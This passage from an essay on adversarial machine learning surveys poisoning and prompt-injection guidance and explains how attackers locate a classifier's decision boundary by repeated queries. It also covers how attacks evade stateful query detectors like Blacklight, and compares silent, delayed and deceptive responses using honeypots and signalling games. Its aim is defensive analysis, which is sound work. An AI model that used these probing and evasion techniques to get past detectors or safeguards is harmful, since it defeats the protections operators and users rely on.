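Industrial equipment is the hardest case, since stopping a pump may be as dangerous as letting it run on false data. Security agencies from seven countries addressed such equipment in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure security. According to SC Media's *CISA issues joint guidance on secure use of AI in OT systems*, the document emphasises human involvement in decisions, failsafe mechanisms and anomaly detection. Involving people in decisions gives attackers a reason to overload them, so a failsafe also has to work when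 nobody responds.

### Official advice and the evidence for it

Official guidance is more specific about preparing for deception than about choosing a response. NIST's 2025 taxonomy lists many defences and their limits, but how an organisation should make decisions given those limits is outside its scope. It also does not recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the application. Defenders must supply the probabilities and costs themselves.

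For poisoned data, NIST recommends cleaning the training set, controlling who can change it and recording where the data came from. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency published with partner agencies, gives more detailed advice:

- Verify data before taking them in, and don't store suspicious data.
- Sign the original data and every later revision.
- Record all changes in a log that nobody can secretly rewrite.
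- Test the model again whenever new data or user feedback enter it.

The log and signatures make it much easier to restore a clean version. They prove only that nobody has changed the data since it was signed, so a record that was false when signed will still pass the check. The advice not to store suspicious data, if a company takes it literally, conflicts with poison forensics, because investigators need the data to trace an attack. Keeping an isolated copy that no model trains on would satisfy both aims. Testing after every update is practical for a model that retrains once a month, but a spam filter that learns from each message would have to start learning in batches.

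CPO Magazine reports that the guidance distinguishes harmless drift, which reduces accuracy gradually, from poisoning, which causes sharp spikes. This test may identify crude attacks, but a defender who relied on it would dismiss gradual poisoning of an online learner as drift.

For prompt injection, NIST suggests monitoring users, acting against those who attack the system, and designing systems on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. A developer might give the model that reads untrusted files no permission to take actions, and pass only its output, in a fixed format, to a separate model with more permissions. This limits what a deceived model can do, but a malware scanner that wrongly labels a file "harmless" in the correct format still lets the file through.

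The evidence that these measures work is uneven. NIST reports that monitoring a model's ordinary error rates usually reveals poisoning that degrades its overall performance, but that targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. Methods that search training data for outliers have worked on image classifiers, but Severi and colleagues found that some of them, including the spectral method, failed against backdoors in malware classifiers when the attacker controlled the files but not their labels. This is realistic because anyone can submit a file to a scanning service that assigns the label itself.

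NIST points out that researchers test defences under different assumptions and with different methods, so their results often can't be compared. A company can get more relevant evidence by planting test cases in its own system and measuring how much each response would have reduced its total losses, including losses from blocking honest files.

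## What a response reveals to the attacker

An attacker who sends a company a malicious file learns whether that version works by seeing whether the company's detection system blocks it. Attackers can use these results to locate the system's decision boundary, the line between the inputs it accepts and those it blocks.

Suppose that an intrusion detector blocks any file transfer above a secret limit, somewhere between 0 and 1,000 MB, and an intruder wants to send as much as possible at once. He first tests 500 MB. If the detector blocks it, the limit is lower, so he tests 250 MB. If that passes, the limit is between 250 and 500, and he tests 375. Each answer halves the interval, so after n tests its width is

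1,000 / 2ⁿ MB

An attacker can narrow the limit to a range of about 1 MB with ten tests, and to about 1 KB with 20. If the detector also reported how far a transfer exceeded the limit, he could find the exact limit from one blocked test.

### How many tests an attacker needs

Most classifiers use many features. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) studies linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. The attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks and one that it accepts. He can submit any other message, but sees only whether the filter blocks it. He also has an ideal message, such as the best sales pitch, and every change to it makes it less useful to him. He needs to find an accepted message that is nearly as useful as the ideal, which he can do without learning the whole classifier.

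If the features are continuous, the lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. The attacker can estimate the relative weights by binary search, one feature at a time. Lowd and Meek proved that, for any ε above zero, he can find a disguise whose cost is within a factor of 1 + ε of the minimum, and that the number of tests grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers describing the problem. Making an estimate ten times as precise takes only three or four more tests per feature.

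Yes-or-no features, such as whether a word appears, make the attacker's task harder. Even determining whether a particular feature can ever change the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no efficient general method is known. But if all changes count equally, an attacker can find a way to get his message accepted with at most twice the minimum number of changes. He starts from the accepted message and works back towards the one he wants to send, undoing a change or replacing two changes with one whenever the filter still accepts the result.

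To see why this works, suppose that five changes would be enough but he is stuck at 11. Undoing any one of the 11 gets the message blocked, so the other ten together fall short of the required shift in the score. If he divides those ten into five pairs, at least one pair must contribute less than a fifth of that shift. The best of the five sufficient changes contributes at least a fifth. He could therefore have replaced the pair with that change, so he wasn't stuck after all. (If the two sets of changes overlap, the argument applies to the changes they don't share.)

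Lowd and Meek tested the method on two spam filters they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of tests ranged from 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and the list of words the attacker could use. The median disguise required at most 17% more word changes than the minimum, and no disguise required over 50% more. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that changed the verdict, which made up 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other.

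At one message per second, 261,000 tests would take three days. Lowd and Meek designed the method to be easy to analyse, and they expected attackers who know something about spam to need far fewer tests. However, their filters never changed and always classified the same message the same way. They left open how well the method works against a filter that is noisy or frequently retrained.

### Detecting the tests

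An attacker who removes one word at a time sends many messages that are nearly the same. Input detectors examine each message separately, so they can't notice this. A detector that remembers earlier inputs can. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual design:

1. The system stores recent queries, or compact summaries of them.
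2. It compares each new query with the stored ones.
3. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, it rejects the query or closes the account.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed this approach for image classifiers in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. Their detector keeps a separate history for each account. A neural network summarises each image so that a slightly rotated copy stays close to the original. The detector flags a query if its average distance from its nearest neighbours in the history is too small. The operator can then close the account immediately, or after a random number of further queries so that the attacker can't tell which query was flagged.

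Chen and colleagues measure security by how many accounts an attacker needs. If an attack takes 10,000 queries and the detector closes each account after 50, the attacker needs 200 accounts. These would cost $3.40 at the 2015 price of Twitter accounts. If each account required a $5 phone number, the phone numbers would cost $1,000.

Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger an alarm. That may still be too many if one alarm closes an account. If each ordinary image had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering an alarm, a customer who submitted 1,000 images would have a 63% chance of losing the account. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice.

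*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) compares each query with every stored query, so switching accounts no longer helps the attacker. It computes a fingerprint for each image, made of short codes from a one-way function. Nearly identical images share most of their codes, but an attacker can't easily work backwards from the codes to find changes that would alter them.

In tests against five attacks that typically need thousands of queries, Blacklight detected four within two to six queries and the fifth within 40 on average. When it rejected every query it flagged, no attack succeeded. In the same comparison, Chen and colleagues' detector flagged fewer than 2% of the attack queries, partly because it clears its history after each alarm. Persistent attacks succeeded against it 78% to 100% of the time.

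Later attacks adapted to such detectors and defeated several of them. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) explains that attackers can vary their queries so that no two are similar enough to raise an alarm. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (June 2026) reported that known attacks bypass Blacklight, and that detectors of this kind may flag honest users whose images are alike, such as stills from a security camera. It also describes an alternative that looks for accounts that send many queries for which the model's top two labels are almost tied. This method doesn't depend on similarity between queries, but an attacker who has come that close to the boundary has probably almost succeeded.

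These detectors may work less well on malware, because a disguised file doesn't have to resemble the original. Meanwhile, thousands of honest people may scan the same installer or successive versions of one program.

#### Many accounts that each ask little

In the file transfer example, ten computers could send one test each, so no single computer would do anything unusual. A shared history can connect the tests, but it also includes everyone's honest queries. If a service receives a million honest queries a day and wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it raises 1,000 false alarms a day. An attacker who adds 20 tests a day accounts for at most 2% of the alarms, even if the detector catches every test.

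Some attackers never query the system. They practise on their own substitute model and submit only the finished disguise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring queries can't detect this.

### Hiding the response

Defenders can instead make the answers less useful.

| Response | What the attacker sees | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Open | An immediate refusal, perhaps with a reason | Every test gives a reliable answer |
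| Delayed | A refusal some time later | The attacker may continue in the meantime |
| Silent | Apparent success, although nothing reaches the target | Honest users don't know that anything is wrong |
| Misleading | A false answer or a decoy | The defender has to keep the pretence consistent |

Delay works best when each test depends on the result of the previous one. If the intruder learns the result of a transfer only the next day, ten tests take ten days, and a company that changes its limit every week would change it before he finished. But an intruder with 31 accounts could test 31 evenly spaced amounts on the same day and narrow the range containing the limit by a factor of 32. In two days he would narrow it by a factor of 1,024, as much as with ten tests in sequence.

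A false answer can waste all the tests that follow it. Suppose the limit is 300 MB and the system falsely reports that the intruder's first test, at 500 MB, was accepted. He then searches between 500 and 1,000 MB. Truthful answers to his later tests lead him to conclude that the limit is just over 500 MB, so the detector blocks his real transfer. If he gets suspicious and repeats the first test, the system has to give the same false answer again.

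#### Facebook's adversarial cycle

In 2011, Stein, Chen and Mangla, in *Facebook Immune System*, described a system that performed 25 billion checks a day on users' actions. They divide the contest with attackers into four phases:

1. **Attack:** the attacker operates undetected.
2. **Detect:** Facebook has noticed the attack but is still preparing its response.
3. **Defense:** the response works, and the attacker hasn't yet noticed.
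4. **Mutate:** the attacker has noticed and is looking for a way around it.

Facebook wanted the first two phases to be short, because the attacker does damage in them, and the last two to be long. Hiding responses lengthens the defense phase. For example, someone using a suspected phishing account could still see the messages it sent, but the intended victims could not. To lengthen the mutate phase, Facebook relied on features that are hard to change. Phishers could easily add punctuation to a message, but they needed networks of hijacked computers to change their internet addresses.

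Stein and colleagues valued speed over accuracy. They would rather accept a 2% false alarm rate today, while an attack affects 1,000 users, than wait until tomorrow for a 1% rate, when it affects 100,000. They chart one phishing attack that the system detected only in the eighth hour, after it had spread through stolen accounts.

The paper presents hiding responses from attackers as a design principle, not an experimental result. The principle seems sound for a social network, where the operator controls what both sender and recipient see. An outside mail filter has less control, because a sender may notice missing replies or check an account at the receiving company.

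#### What hiding costs

Silent blocking is hardest on people the system has wrongly flagged. In the earlier example, 99 of the 179 alarms were false. Suppose each alarm blocks one account, and an honest user appeals within one day of an open block but takes 30 days to notice a silent one. If each day costs the user $5, silent blocking adds 99 × 29 × $5, or about $14,400. To justify that cost, it would have to prevent about $180 of additional harm for each of the 80 real attackers.

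To find wrongly flagged users without waiting for complaints, Facebook could take no action against a small group of flagged users and check, for instance, whether people rejected the friend requests that a classifier had labelled unwanted. However, this would let some real attacks go ahead.

Delaying a ban has a similar drawback. If the operator closes an account only after 20 more queries and answers them truthfully, the intruder looking for the transfer limit gets more than enough information to find it. A phisher whose messages no longer arrive may still control a stolen account and misuse it in other ways.

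Blocking messages silently hides the block only for a while. Lowd and Meek's attacker sends his test messages to an account he owns, and a phisher can include such an account among his recipients. Facebook tried to deceive attackers who checked this way too. But even a phisher without a test account can count clicks. If 1% of people normally click on his link, the chance that 300 delivered messages get no clicks is only about 5%, so getting none suggests that his messages were blocked.

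### Honeypots inside a real server

A more elaborate misleading response makes the attack appear to succeed. *Automating Cyberdeception Evaluation with Deep Learning* (Ayoade, Araujo and colleagues, 2020) evaluates an intrusion detector that works with "honey-patches". An ordinary patch repairs a software flaw, so attempts to exploit it fail. A honey-patch also repairs the flaw, but it moves anyone who tries to exploit it into a decoy copy of the server, where the attacker continues and the defender records what he does.

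The detector learns from these recordings as labelled examples of attacks, since nobody has a legitimate reason to be in the decoy. Ayoade and colleagues tested it on simulated traffic with scripted attacks on real software flaws. The best version caught 93.6% of attacks, with a reported false alarm rate of 0.01%. Four detectors trained only on normal traffic caught between 47% and 85%, with false alarm rates from 0.2% to 41%.

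They then simulated attackers who disguised the sizes of their network packets. The precision figures assume that 1% of events are attacks.

| Attacker's disguise | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 0.01% | 99% |
| Pads every packet to full size | 75.8% | 0.96% | 44% |
| Copies sizes at random from normal traffic | 82.8% | 6.02% | 12% |
| Imitates normal sizes with less padding | 79.3% | 6.17% | 11% |

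The fall in precision is much more serious than the fall in the detection rate. It may also understate the problem, because the detector had trained on disguised attacks before each of these tests. The 0.01% figure is too precise for 3,400 test cases, since a single false alarm would give a rate of at least 0.03%.

The comparison supports learning from labelled attacks, but doesn't show that decoys are the best source of them. No human attacker tried to recognise the decoy. An attacker who recognised it could fill it with normal-looking activity, which the detector would then learn to treat as an attack.

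### Signalling games with evidence

Whether detection changes an attacker's behaviour depends on how he expects the defender to respond to an alarm. Economists study such situations as signalling games, in which a sender knows his own type and chooses a message. A receiver sees the message, forms a belief about the sender's type and chooses an action. *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) describes a version with an imperfect detector, which gives the receiver evidence about whether the message is deceptive.

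*Dynamic Bayesian Games for Adversarial and Defensive Cyber Deception* (Huang and Zhu, 2018) gives an example that becomes a small game of this kind when a detector is added. A user, who is either legitimate or an attacker, can ask for extra privileges on a computer system, and the defender permits or refuses the request. If every stake is 1, the defender gains 1 for a correct decision and loses 1 for a wrong one. Any user gains 1 from permission, loses 1 from refusal, and gets 0 by not asking.

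Suppose that 100 of 1,000 users are attackers and that everyone asks. The detector raises an alarm for 80% of attackers and 5% of legitimate users:

| | Attackers | Legitimate users | Probability of an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| No alarm | 20 | 855 | 2.3% |

With equal stakes, the defender should refuse anyone who is more likely than not to be an attacker. She therefore refuses after an alarm and permits otherwise. Under this policy, an attacker who asks has a 20% chance of gaining 1 and an 80% chance of losing 1, for an average of −0.6, so he would do better not to ask.

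But this isn't an equilibrium, because the defender's best response would then change. If no attacker asks, every alarm is false, and the defender should ignore them all. Then attackers should start asking again. In equilibrium, attackers ask just often enough that an alarm leaves the defender at exactly 50%:

100 × (share who ask) × 0.80 = 900 × 0.05

The share is 56%. The defender refuses 62.5% of the requests that raise an alarm. An attacker who asks therefore has a 50% chance of getting permission and gains nothing on average, so he does equally well whether or not he asks.

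The share of attackers who ask falls to 45% if the detection rate rises to 100%. It falls further, to 28%, if the false alarm rate halves, because the defender can then trust an alarm even when few attackers are asking.

#### When detection has no effect on attackers

The detector doesn't deter anyone if its alarms can't change the defender's decision. If only 1% of users were attackers, an alarm would raise the probability that a user is an attacker to 14%, and the defender would permit the request anyway. If 95% were attackers, she would refuse even without an alarm. With these error rates, and if every user makes a request, the detector's result can change her decision only when attackers make up between about 6% and 83% of users.

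Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in a game where both types of sender want the receiver to guess wrong. This could describe a defender who wants intruders to mistake real servers for honeypots and honeypots for real servers. When one type is very common, the receiver ignores the evidence, and both types can send the same message. When neither type is very common, they can't both send the same message in equilibrium, except in one borderline case, and have to vary their messages. If the detector raises many alarms, even an honest message can mislead the receiver, because a false alarm may persuade the receiver that the message is a lie.

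Detection also doesn't deter attackers who lose nothing when the defender refuses them. Someone with a free, disposable account gains on average from any attempt that might succeed, so they have no reason to make fewer attempts, even though the detector stops some of them.

These models assume that both sides know the detector's error rates and each other's payoffs. They also treat the error rates as fixed, but an adaptive attacker works to lower the detection rate.

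### Should the defence be secret?

The privileges example can also compare secrecy with openness. These are the results per 1,000 users, 100 of them attackers:

| What attackers know | Attackers who ask | Attackers who succeed | Legitimate users refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't know about the detector | 100 | 20 | 45 |
| They know its error rates | 56 | 28 | 28 |
| They also know that the defender will refuse 65% of alarms | 0 | 0 | 29 |

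In the first row, the defender refuses every request that raises an alarm. Fewer attackers succeed than in the second row, so secrecy helps while it lasts. But the third row is better for preventing attacks. If the defender publicly commits to refusing 65% of the requests that raise an alarm, an attacker expects to lose 0.04 by asking, so he stays away. The commitment has to be credible, perhaps because software enforces it, since every refusal hurts a legitimate user once attackers stay away. It also wouldn't deter the attacker with a disposable account.

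The best argument for secrecy is that attackers need time and money to overcome it. Facebook hid its responses to create this kind of delay, which is useful when the defender can change tactics faster than attackers can learn them. But the delay can be very short. Ten answers were enough to locate a secret transfer limit, and attackers can also learn secrets from former employees or by buying the same security product.

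Publication lets outsiders find weaknesses before a defender relies on the system. Blacklight's public design helped researchers who wanted to defeat it, but it also let users learn that the detector had failed, which they might otherwise have learned only from an attack. Some defences need little secrecy. Alfeld and colleagues publish which data they will verify, and the Twitter-based exploit forecaster had no secret features.

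The 2011 paper on Facebook revealed that the site might hide phishers' messages from their targets, but not which accounts it suspected at the time. Similarly, a defender can reasonably publish the method and keep secret only details that are easy to replace, such as the current threshold or the random choice of files to audit. Tests of the system should still assume that attackers know those details, in case they leak.
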